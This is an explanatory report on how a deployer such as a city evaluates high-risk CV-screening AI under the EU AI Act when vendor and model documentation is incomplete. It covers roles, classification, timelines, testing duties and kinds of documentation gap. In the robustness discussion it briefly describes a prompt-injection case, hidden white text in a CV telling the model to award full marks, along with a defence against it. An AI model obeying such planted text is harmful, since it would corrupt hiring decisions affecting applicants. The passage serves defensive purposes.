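# How deployers evaluate high-risk AI systems when provider documentation is incomplete

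## Who is responsible for what under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. The Act bans a short list of practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, imposes transparency duties on some others and places few requirements on the rest. Most of the high-risk requirements fall on the provider, the company that supplies the system, which must test it, document it and give customers the information they need to use it properly. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties, but its decisions go wrong if the system handles its cases badly, and it may have too little information to foresee this. Deployer evaluation is the testing and judgement a deployer uses to decide whether a system is good enough for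 its own use.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU AI Act and moved its most important dates. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman. Explanations of the Act from before that summer are therefore often out of date. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, marks the additions and deletions in the Act's text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

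### The city, the vendor and the model company

A hypothetical city government hires several hundred people a year, from care assistants to civil engineers, and gets far more applications than its recruiters can read closely. It buys a screening product from a software vendor. The product compares each CV and cover letter with the job description, then gives the applicant a score and a short written reason. Recruiters see the applicants in order of score and spend most of their time near the top of the list. The vendor sends each application, with its own instructions, through an API (an interface that lets one company's software call another's) to a language model that another company runs and that the vendor did not train.

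Article 3 of the Act defines the roles of the city, the vendor and the company that supplies the underlying AI model. That company's model is a general-purpose one, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many systems. "Model provider" is a clearer name for the company than "provider", which the Act uses for suppliers of both models and systems. The vendor is the provider of the AI system because it developed the screening product and sells it under its own name. It is also a "downstream provider" because its system integrates an AI model. The city is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority and for something other than a personal, non-professional activity.

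The provider also defines the system's intended purpose, which covers the intended use and its context and conditions. Under Article 3, this includes what the provider says in sales materials, as well as in the instructions for use and technical documentation. If the provider promises in a brochure that the system ranks reliably for any post in any European language, that promise is part of the intended purpose, even if the manual describes a narrower use.

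Software engineers use these words differently. To an engineer, deploying a model means getting it to run in a live product, so the vendor's developers will say that they "deployed" the language model, and the model company may well address its safety advice to "deployers" when it means firms like the vendor. Under the Act, the vendor is a provider. If a city official reads during procurement that "the deployer is responsible for testing" and doesn't know which meaning the writer intended, the city and the vendor may each leave the tests to the other.

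A harder case is a bank whose engineers build a tool to screen job applications for the bank's own recruiters, using a model they access through an API. The bank is the tool's provider, even though it sells nothing and an engineer would call it a deployer. Article 3 defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use". The bank also becomes the deployer once its recruiters start using the tool. Hiring a consultancy to write the code would probably not change this, because the definition also covers having a system developed.

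The bank has the duties of both provider and deployer, even if its internal tool carries no brand. One could argue that an unbranded tool is not put into service under anyone's name, but that reading would give the words "for own use" almost no effect, and there is little reason for a court to prefer it. Unlike the city, the bank knows how its own tool works, though it may know just as little about the underlying model.

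A deployer can take on the provider's obligations after purchase if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or uses a general tool for a high-risk purpose.

### Why recruitment software is high-risk

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk based on their intended purpose. The language model inside the city's product is not itself high-risk, and its supplier must follow a separate chapter of the Act on general-purpose models.

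Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first, based on product safety law, applies if the system is a product covered by the EU legislation listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and if that legislation requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. The 2026 amendment narrowed this category slightly, so that software used solely for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

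The other route is the list of uses in Annex III, which is the one that covers the city's product. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use, along with exam scoring and credit scoring. The Commission warns that people often cannot find out why a system reached its result, which makes it hard to tell whether a hiring decision treated someone unfairly.

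A vendor may reply that its product only helps a recruiter to decide. Article 6(3) does have an exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm. It covers systems intended for a narrow procedural task, for improving the result of work that a human has already completed, for detecting patterns or deviations in past decisions, or for a task preparatory to an assessment. But the exception never applies to a system that profiles people, even if its task could be called preparatory, such as ranking CVs before a human reads them. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, with performance at work as one of the listed examples. Scoring how well an applicant suits a job is hard to describe as anything but profiling. A tool that only converted CVs into a common format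 would be much more likely to qualify for the exception.

The European Commission published its own reading on 19 May 2026 in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the draft, classification depends heavily on how the provider presents its system. If a provider describes a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. Ruling out recruitment in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples and marketing promote that use. The law firm Osborne Clarke warned in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the Article 6(3) exception could be narrower than many providers expect. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret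 the Act authoritatively.

The provider classifies its own system, under the supervision of national authorities. A provider that relies on the exception to high-risk classification must write down its reasoning before it supplies the system, and must register. It must show that reasoning to the authorities on request, but Article 6(4) does not require it to show customers. A city that is told "our product isn't high-risk" should still ask for the document, since even a refusal is informative.

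### Four activities that are easy to confuse

Suppose the screening product tends to give low scores to applicants who earned their degrees abroad. Whether and when anyone notices depends on the kind of assessment they do.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which demonstrates whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider works from its own description of the intended purpose and with all its likely customers in mind. If its test data included few foreign degrees, it may complete the assessment without discovering a problem in how the system handles them.

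The city's own evaluation concerns its applicants, posts and recruiters. For example, staff could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in where the degree comes from and compare the scores. None of the roughly seventy definitions now in Article 3 covers this activity. The nearest is "testing in real-world conditions", a temporary trial outside the laboratory whose purposes include verifying that a system conforms with the Act, whereas the city wants to find out whether the product suits it as an employer.

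Article 27 requires certain deployers, including public bodies, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe how their use of it could affect people's rights, then notify the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) of the results. Because the form is a questionnaire, a city could in principle complete it, and name applicants with foreign degrees as a group at risk, without running its hiring system on any CVs.

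Once the system is in use, the vendor must collect and review its customers' experience to spot any need for correction, and Article 26 requires the city to monitor the system too. This monitoring might reveal the low scores, but only after some applicants have lost their chance of an interview, and only if somebody reads the applications at the bottom of the list. Recruiters who start from the top have little reason to do that.

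### What applies now and what waits until 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards, late national arrangements for governance and conformity assessment, and a heavier compliance burden than expected.

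The law presumes that a system conforming to harmonised standards meets the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the two European bodies responsible for the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had produced one harmonised standard, which covers quality management at AI providers.

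According to the European Commission's summary of Article 111 in its draft guidelines, systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly. If a system is intended for public authorities, however, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The summary follows the wording from before the article was amended, so a city that buys a system before December 2027 would need to check the amended article to know whether the 2027 date binds its vendor.

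In December 2026, a vendor that gives the city only a six-page brochure does not break the Act's documentation rules for high-risk systems. What the city can demand depends mainly on its contract and on data protection law, which the Act leaves in place.

Several other parts of the Act already apply:

- Most of the prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. One bars systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and an add-on that judged applicants' emotions from video interviews would probably fall under it. The newest, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026, as reported in EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026).
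- Providers and deployers must support AI literacy among the staff who work with their systems. This duty also dates from February 2025, but the amendment weakened it. The old text required measures to ensure, as far as possible, a "sufficient level" of literacy; the new one requires measures to support its development and guarantees no particular level for anyone.
- Model providers have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Those whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. It is therefore worth the city's while to ask which model the vendor uses and how old it is.
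- Transparency duties, which help people to recognise when they are dealing with an AI system, began to apply on 2 August 2026.

### Which Commission guidance exists

In December 2025 the Commission announced a long list of guidelines that it would develop during 2026, as MLex reported in *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The list is in the European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but the copies still circulating do not show which guidelines have since appeared. As far as public announcements show, the guidelines that matter most to deployers had the following status in early December 2026.

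| Promised guidance | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Classification of high-risk systems | Draft of 19 May 2026 |
| Template for the fundamental rights impact assessment | Draft of 16 November 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems | No draft |
| Obligations of providers and deployers of high-risk systems | No draft |
| Responsibilities along the AI value chain | In preparation, no draft |
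| Transparency duties under Article 50 | Final, 20 July 2026 |

The transparency guidelines are the only final text in the table, and they do not cover the high-risk requirements. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reported the guidelines' publication. The Commission also promised guidance on serious incidents, substantial modification, post-market monitoring and simplified quality management for smaller companies. Those topics concern providers more than deployers, and readers who need that guidance can check its current status.

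Article 6(5) of the Act required the Commission to issue the classification guidelines by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*) and had not published a final version by early December. *Draft high risk guidelines*, an issue of the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of 2026 as the target, but it is a weak source for this.

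The value-chain guidelines should explain how responsibility is divided between a model company, a vendor and a city. Until these and the guidelines on deployers' obligations are published, the most useful official text for the city is probably the explanatory notice that accompanies the draft rights-assessment template. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the notice covers which deployers must do the assessment, when they must do it, and how it relates to the provider's own obligations. The Commission is accepting comments on the template and the notice until 15 January 2027.

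## What the provider must test and document when its system uses another company's model

From 2 December 2027, the vendor of the CV-screening product will have to comply with Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which cover how a provider designs, tests and documents a high-risk system. These articles will apply in full even though the vendor cannot look inside the language model, which another company trained. The Act does require the two companies to agree on what help the vendor will get.

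### Why the vendor answers for the model too

Articles 8 to 15 apply to the finished system, including any parts its provider bought from another company. If the language model undervalues applicants with career breaks, the screening product probably will too, and the product's provider is responsible for finding that out.

The vendor is also better placed to do so. Many of the requirements depend on the intended purpose, and the model company may not know that anyone ranks job applicants with its model, which other customers use to draft emails, write code and summarise contracts. But the model company knows things that the vendor cannot discover, such as what the training data contained. Under Recital 88 of the Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*), suppliers should therefore give the system's provider the information and access it needs, but the vendor remains responsible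 for compliance.

### Tests, data and accuracy

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life, and the European Commission's *Article 9* shows that the 2026 amendment did not change this article's wording. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Before sale, it must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.

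A metric is a quantity to measure, and a threshold is the value that counts as a pass. For the CV screener, the vendor could measure how often a score moves by more than five points when only the applicant's name changes, and set 2% of test CVs as the limit. The threshold is probabilistic, meaning that it requires a low failure rate but can't guarantee there will be no failures, because a test covers only a sample of cases and a language model may respond to the same request differently each time. The vendor has to set the threshold before testing. Otherwise, a vendor that finds its product fails in 4% of cases could decide that 5% is acceptable.

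Article 9 gives no figures for acceptable risk, and the vendor decides what is acceptable until an authority disagrees. The article also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The vendor must consider what training and working context to expect among its customers, but if a city's recruiters never scroll past the twentieth name, that problem is partly outside the vendor's analysis.

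Article 10 requires data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. A vendor that sells to European public employers would struggle to defend a test set of American software engineers' CVs. But a test set could represent public-sector recruitment in general and still contain few applications like this city's. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the cases in the test and those in use.

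It is less clear how Article 10 applies to a vendor that did not train a model. Under paragraph 6, if the development of a system did not use techniques involving the training of AI models, the data rules apply only to the testing data. The vendor can argue that this describes its own work. One could reply that the product does use such techniques, because somebody trained the model inside it, so the training data must also meet the standard. The vendor would then have to show that the enormous body of text used to train a general-purpose model was representative for recruitment, which it has no means of doing. The vendor's reading is more workable, and paragraph 6 supports it by referring to the "development" of the system. But the non-binding summary in the European Commission's *Article 10* extends the requirements to all data sets, even where no training took place.

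On either reading, the vendor's test data must meet the standard, and that is the part a deployer most needs. If the vendor has fine-tuned the model (trained it further, for instance on past applications), the rules should also apply to the data used for that training. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives the Act's definition of testing data as data for "an independent evaluation" of the system before sale. "Independent" here probably means independent of the training data, so the vendor's own staff can do the evaluation.

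Tests for ethnic bias may need data about ethnicity, which EU data protection law restricts. The amendment permits such tests under a new Article 4a, available on EUR-Lex. A provider may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate, and only if no other party gets access to the sensitive data. The second condition is awkward for a vendor whose model runs on another company's servers. The vendor could keep the ethnicity records itself, send only the CVs through the API and then match the scores to the records, although a CV can also reveal someone's ethnicity or religion.

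Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use (European Commission, *Article 15*). It isn't obvious what accuracy means for a CV screener, because there is no list of correct scores. The provider might report how often the system and experienced recruiters choose the same ten applicants, or how often they agree on who belongs in the top half. The second figure will usually be higher. Neither would show that the recruiters were right, and a system that copied their prejudices would do well on both. Since the Act prescribes no metric, two providers' accuracy figures may not be comparable.

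Robustness means resilience to errors and inconsistencies, such as a badly scanned CV or an unusual layout. Cybersecurity includes resistance to manipulation, such as an applicant adding white text on a white background that tells the model to award full marks. The vendor can defend against this without changing the model, by removing hidden text from CVs first. The Commission's research service (JRC, 2023) concluded that measures elsewhere in a system can sometimes make up for weak security in the model, but that compliance may not be feasible for some high-risk systems built on emerging techniques. The law on robustness and cybersecurity is also unsettled. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identified legal shortcomings in the provisions on both.

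### What the city receives and what stays in the vendor's file

The provider gives deployers instructions for use and writes a longer file, the technical documentation, for national authorities and, where one is involved, the outside body that assesses the product. Article 13(3) sets out the minimum contents of the instructions, and the amendment did not change it. The European Commission's *Article 13* shows that several of these items are conditional.

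| Information for deployers | When the provider must include it |
|---|---|
| Name and contact details of the provider | Always |
| Intended purpose | Always |
| Levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity found in testing and expected in use, with accuracy metrics and known circumstances that could affect them | Always |
| Known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Always |
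| Human oversight measures | Always |
| Computing needs, expected lifetime, maintenance and software updates | Always |
| Performance for specific persons or groups | "When appropriate" |
| Input specifications, or other relevant information about the training, validation and testing data | "When appropriate" |
| Features that help to explain the output | "Where applicable" |
| Information for interpreting the output | "Where applicable" |
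| How to collect, store and interpret logs | "Where relevant" |
| Changes that the provider planned at the time of the first conformity assessment | If there are any |

The two items marked "when appropriate" are among those the city needs most. Without figures for groups, the city could see an overall accuracy of 90% and not know that results are much worse for older applicants or those with foreign degrees. Without input specifications, it may not know that the vendor tested only CVs in English. Article 13 does not define when these items are appropriate, so the vendor will initially decide whether to include them. The vendor would have trouble justifying their omission for a recruitment product, though, because the article generally aims to let deployers interpret the output and use it appropriately, and discrimination between groups is one of the most obvious risks in hiring.

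The vendor should have the figures anyway. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the technical documentation includes the degree of accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used, without the words "when appropriate" (although the whole annex applies only "as applicable to the relevant AI system"). The file also has to contain:

- the system's architecture and main design choices, and how the provider used or modified any third party's pre-trained systems
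- the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts
- the test logs and all test reports, with dates and signatures
- an explanation of why the performance metrics suit the system
- a detailed description of the risk management system

Articles 11 and 13 give the city no right to see this file, but it can still ask for particular parts. A request for "the signed test reports and the accuracy figures by group" is harder to deflect than one for "more information". Smaller vendors may have less to hand over. The European Commission's *Article 11* now lets small mid-cap companies, as well as small and medium-sized ones, provide a simplified version of the Annex IV elements, using a form that the Commission must produce.

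The item on planned changes covers only changes that the vendor settled in advance. The model company may replace or adjust its model on a schedule that the vendor doesn't control, and a replacement could alter every applicant's score without being listed as a planned change in the vendor's documents. The duty to describe maintenance and software updates might cover some of these changes, but the city would do better to ask which version of the model the vendor tested and what happens when that version is withdrawn.

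### The written agreement with the model company

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. For the CV screener, that could mean a list of the model's known weaknesses, access to an unchanging version for testing, and a contact at the model company for questions after an incident.

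The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* lists AI models among the things a third party may supply. The old wording listed systems, tools, services, components and processes, so readers had to infer that "components" included models. By April 2026, parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to model providers and make breaches punishable, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*.

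Article 25(4) does not list what the agreement should contain, but the amendment added a usable checklist to Article 25(2), which covers cases where one company turns another's existing AI system into a high-risk one and becomes its provider. The original provider must, where relevant, provide sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. A vendor that buys access to a model could reasonably ask for the same things. The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models, may also publish voluntary contract terms.

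Companies that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence do not have to make such an agreement. A vendor that uses an open-source program to extract text from PDF files, for example, needs nothing in writing from the programmers who maintain it. The exception does not cover general-purpose AI models, so a company that lets anyone download its language model cannot rely on it.

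It is hard to see how the duty would work for a freely downloadable model, since the company that published it may never have heard of the vendor. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that the duty should arise only where a supplier has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. That would spare suppliers obligations they could not have anticipated. But many publishers of open models would then owe nothing under Article 25(4), and it would be difficult to explain why the legislators excluded those models from the exception. Schnurr wrote before the amendment was adopted, as part of a think tank's series. The think tank's members that supported or contributed to the series included Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Large technology companies have an obvious interest in a narrow duty, though that is no reason to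 dismiss the argument.

The same problem arises if the vendor reaches the model through a cloud company. Article 25(4), read literally, requires an agreement between the vendor and each supplier. Schnurr prefers a chain, in which the vendor asks the cloud company and the cloud company asks the model company. This is more practical where the vendor has no relationship with the model company, but there is little in the Act about what the companies further up the chain owe each other. The cloud company may have agreed in its contract with the vendor to provide cooperation that it has no right to demand from anyone else.

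Even a supplier covered by the duty can refuse some requests. It must provide what the vendor needs to meet a specific obligation under the Act, and Schnurr suggests that the vendor may ask for more as the supplier's contribution to the system's risks grows. By that measure, the CV vendor can ask for a lot, because the model does most of the assessing. The supplier may keep model weights, source code and internal documentation secret. Schnurr proposes that a trusted third party or a public authority could examine highly sensitive material in the vendor's place, though Article 25(4) does not currently provide a separate legal basis for either arrangement.

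### What the vendor can test without the model company

Schnurr notes that a provider can, in principle, test the final system's performance independently. The table applies Schnurr's categories of information to the CV screener.

| Subject | What the vendor can produce itself | What it needs from the model company |
|---|---|---|
| Risks (Article 9) | An analysis of what can go wrong in ranking applicants, and tests of the finished product | Risks already found in the model, countermeasures, and the scope of earlier testing |
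| Data (Article 10) | The origin and make-up of its test CVs and of any fine-tuning data | The general content, quality checks and known gaps of the training data |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Agreement with recruiters, and changes in score across names, layouts, languages and repeated runs | Known triggers of poor performance, vulnerabilities and coming updates |
| Logs (Article 12) | Applications sent, answers received and scores shown | Logs on the model company's own servers |
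| Problems after sale (Articles 72 and 73) | Customers' complaints and repeated tests | Incidents in other products that use the same model, and fixes |

Most of the evidence about how the product treats applicants is in the middle column. If the vendor says that only the model company has accuracy figures, the city should not accept that answer. The model company's figures may measure how well the model answers exam questions or writes code, but they would not show whether this product, with this vendor's instructions, ranks engineers sensibly.

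The right-hand column matters more for explaining results and for knowing how long they will last. If tests show lower scores for applicants with foreign degrees, the vendor can change its instructions to the model and retest without knowing the cause, but information about the training data might have led it to look for the problem earlier. Also, if the vendor tests with CVs that have been on the internet for years, the model may have seen them during training, perhaps along with somebody's ratings, and the results could overstate how well the system works. The vendor can't check this from outside, though it can reduce the risk by writing new CVs.

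Model updates are probably the most serious dependency. If the model company changes the model behind the API, the vendor's test results no longer describe the current product. The vendor can detect some changes by resubmitting the same CVs every week, but only after the new version has processed applications to the city. Only the model company can provide advance notice and a fixed model version.

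### What a CE mark on recruitment software means

Providers of biometric systems must involve a notified body, an outside assessor, in the conformity assessment if neither harmonised standards nor the Commission's substitute specifications exist. Recruitment software lacks this safeguard because the European Commission's *Article 43* page assigns the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include employment, to "internal control" without a notified body. That page still shows the wording from before the amendment, but the changes described in the recitals on EUR-Lex concern systems that are also regulated products, so they do not affect ordinary recruitment software.

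*Annex VI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the three checks that make up internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies. It also verifies that its development process and its plans for monitoring the AI system after sale match that documentation. The procedure requires no new tests, so its value depends on the tests already in the documentation. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) presents this part of the process as questions for the provider, such as whether it has a risk management system in place.

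The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system, as Langley describes in *EU AI Act conformity assessment explained*. On recruitment software, the CE mark normally means that the vendor has examined its own product and takes legal responsibility for the result. Buyers who know the mark from medical devices may assume that an outside body has examined the product. The mark still has some value to the city, because a false declaration exposes the vendor to enforcement and because a file with signed test reports should exist. But it doesn't show how large the tests were, whether the thresholds were strict or whether the product suits the city's vacancies.

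If a vendor displays a CE mark on its recruitment software before December 2027, the city should ask what the mark refers to, since the requirements for high-risk systems will not yet apply. The Commission can later require outside assessment for recruitment software.

### Where the requirements fit generative AI badly

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, examined whether an engineering team could implement each requirement in Articles 8 to 15, as written, for a system based on a large language model, and concluded that it often could not. They describe seven gaps, which they attribute to rules written for predictive systems, where the possible outputs are limited and the same input always gives the same result. They also built 43 automated checks and applied them to two companies' systems. One was a chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field, searching 84,000 documents and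 answering 12,000 questions a day, and the other wrote marketing text.

Several of the gaps concern outputs that vary and systems that change. A language model can give the same CV two different scores, and it is unclear what good data governance under Article 10 means when nobody can reproduce the output. The chatbot's operators did not record the setting that controlled this randomness, so customers with identical questions could get contradictory advice and no record would explain why. Article 9 requires continuous risk management, but Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification", and rewording the instructions or updating the documents a system searches may not count as one. The chatbot's operators rebuilt its document index three times in six weeks without a new assessment, and the rate of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose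 from 3.2% to 7.1%. A vendor that tests its CV screener once and then keeps adjusting its instructions could have the same problem.

The vendor also cannot document the model's training data in detail, so it has to rely on the model company's public summary, although it can document any data it added itself. The chatbot's operators could trace the source of only 67% of their own fine-tuning examples. A large model may also have abilities that its makers did not predict, so a list of "reasonably foreseeable" risks may leave some out. Human oversight is another gap, because software can act faster than a person can intervene. The chatbot's staff reviewed 50 answers a day out of 12,000. The speed problem affects the CV screener less than an automatic agent, since a recruiter can still read the applications before anyone is rejected.

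The last two gaps concern measurement and matter most to an evaluator. Article 15 requires appropriate robustness but sets no number, and common fairness measures count definite outcomes, so they can miss unequal treatment in a language model's wording. Paul and Nandy tested for this by submitting 500 queries that differed only in the customer's apparent characteristics. Of the eight features they compared in the answers, including the strength of the recommendation and the amount of hedging, three differed significantly between groups. The CV screener's numerical scores allow simpler tests, but its written reasons could show the same problem. For example, it might give two applicants 74 points each but describe one as "a strong candidate" and the other as "possibly suitable", which a recruiter would read differently.

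For robustness, Paul and Nandy calculate a pass mark from figures that the company has to declare:

threshold = the higher of (minimum) and (provider's claimed level − tolerated drop)

Suppose the vendor claims that 96% of CVs get nearly the same score when submitted twice, the tolerated drop is two percentage points, and the minimum is 90%. The threshold is then 94%, and a measured result of 92% fails. If the vendor had claimed only 85%, the 90% minimum would apply, so the vendor could not pass just by making a low claim. The minimum is meant to come from a published benchmark or a harmonised standard. Without a suitable one for CV screening, somebody has to choose the number, and the method's main advantage is that others can see the choice and object to it.

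The checks found the same twelve problems as a manual audit, eight in the chatbot and four in the marketing system. For the chatbot, they took 18 hours of work, compared with 72 for the manual audit. The comparison covered only two systems, and both methods could miss the same problems. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that what counts as a failure also depends on their interpretation of the Act. They often use "deployer" in the engineers' sense, so their advice that a deployer should document its fine-tuning data applies to the vendor, not the city.

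## What counts as incomplete documentation, and how to get the missing information

A documentation gap is a fact that a deployer needs for a decision about using a system but cannot establish from the material it has. For example, a vendor can supply 200 pages about its CV-screening product without saying whether it tested any CVs from care assistants. Those pages have a gap if a city wants to use the product for care posts. A six-page brochure might have no gaps for a customer with a narrower plan.

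### Starting from the decision

To find the gaps, the city can list the decisions it has to make. It might need to decide whether to use the product for care posts, whether to accept CVs in other languages, and how far down the ranked list recruiters must read. An official can then write down what information would change each decision. If the product ranked care applicants little better than chance, the city wouldn't use it for those posts, so it needs to know how well the product ranks them. It probably doesn't need to know how many parameters the language model has, because it is hard to think of a figure that would change the city's plans.

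The number of facts missing from a system's documentation can be a misleading guide to how hard the system is to classify. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, used a language model to search the documentation of two open-source systems for 44 facts that help to determine a system's risk level under the Act, such as its field of use and degree of autonomy. The search left 38 facts unknown for a tool that ranks CVs, and 39 for a tool that analyses medical scans and predicts body statistics from them. All five AI ethics experts who assessed the results nevertheless considered the CV tool high-risk, presumably because its purpose was enough to classify it. Three considered the medical tool high-risk, one thought it was prohibited and one could not tell.

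The count also makes the documentation look worse than it is. Some of the 44 facts concern practices that the Act bans, and few developers would think to state that their hiring tool avoids them. The researchers chose open-source projects because high-risk systems on the market are often proprietary, so the figures do not show how much commercial vendors leave out. The figures also do not measure how often performance results are missing, and the city needs those results most.

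### Five kinds of gap

The information the city needs may be known but withheld, never measured, measured on other cases, out of date, or too vague to use. Knowing which helps, because asking for more documents will not produce a result that nobody has measured.

Suppose the vendor has compared the scores of applicants over and under 50 and put the results in its technical documentation, but tells customers only that the product agreed with recruiters 90% of the time. The vendor is withholding results it already has. The city can ask for them, offer to keep them confidential, or make their disclosure a condition of the purchase.

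If the product hasn't been tested on applicants with foreign degrees, someone has to run that test. A published figure can hide this gap, because the vendor can truthfully report an error rate for a group it has barely tested. If a test set of 400 CVs contains only six from people with foreign degrees, a single misjudged CV changes that group's error rate by about 17 percentage points.

The vendor may also have good results from other kinds of applicants, such as software engineers applying to private companies. Their CVs tend to list programming languages and projects, while an applicant for a care post may have a short CV and have learned the work by looking after a relative. The city needs to know which posts the vendor's test covered, and will usually have to test the system on some of its own posts.

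Test results go out of date when the model behind the product changes. If the vendor tested its product in March and switched to a new model version in September, the March report still correctly describes the old product, which the city can no longer buy.

A claim such as "95% accurate" is too vague to use. If 50 of 1,000 applicants deserve an interview, a product that rejected everybody would be right about the other 950, making it 95% accurate. The vendor may well mean something better, but the city can't tell without knowing what counted as a correct answer, who decided that and how many CVs the vendor used. "Tested for bias in line with industry standards" is vaguer still, because it contains no result.

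A single test can have several of these problems, such as being both old and about the wrong jobs. It is hardest for an outsider to tell whether a vendor is withholding a result or never had one, because the vendor can answer "that's confidential" in both cases. The city should therefore first ask whether a test exists, when the vendor ran it and how many CVs it covered. The answers would be of little use to a competitor, so a refusal suggests there was no test, although the sales staff may not know.

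### What authorities, vendors and deployers learn about the model

Information about the language model reaches the city only through the vendor, and the Act requires less of it at each step. Article 53 requires model providers to prepare one file that the AI Office and national authorities can request, and another for downstream providers such as the vendor. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the authorities' file, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* page has the shorter list for downstream providers. The last column of the table shows what the vendor will have to give the city under Article 13 from December 2027.

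| Subject | Authorities, on request | Vendor | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Only the intended purpose of the vendor's product |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training methods and reasons for the main design choices | Yes | No | No |
| Data used for the model | Type, origin and curation, as well as quantity, selection and methods for detecting bias | Type, origin and curation | Relevant information about the system's data, "when appropriate" |
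| Results of the model's evaluation | Yes | Not on the list | Results for the finished product |

The difference in the data row matters for recruitment. A model company could tell the vendor that it trained the model on public web pages, books and licensed text, and filtered out duplicates and poor-quality material. That might cover the items in Annex XII, but it would not help the vendor work out why the model undervalues foreign degrees. The company's methods for detecting bias would be more useful, but only the authorities' list includes them.

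The vendor can argue for more information than Annex XII lists. The list is a minimum, and Article 53(1)(b) also requires information that gives downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enables them to comply with the Act. If the model company knows that its model often misreads employment dates, it should probably tell a vendor that uses the model to assess CVs, even though the annex doesn't mention this. A downstream provider that doesn't receive the required information can complain to the AI Office under Article 89. The city cannot use that procedure because it is only a deployer.

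Most free and open-source models with public weights are exempt from the duty to prepare these two files, so a vendor that uses one may receive no Annex XII information. But the vendor can run the model on its own computers, examine how it works and keep the same version for as long as it likes, so its test results are less likely to go out of date. The city should ask which kind of model the product uses, because this affects which gaps the vendor can close without help.

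The city has no right to either of the model company's files, just as it has no right to the vendor's technical documentation. The vendor may choose to share what it has received, but its contract with the model company may forbid that. The city is better off finding this out before it buys the product than when an applicant complains.

### What a bank and its researchers found

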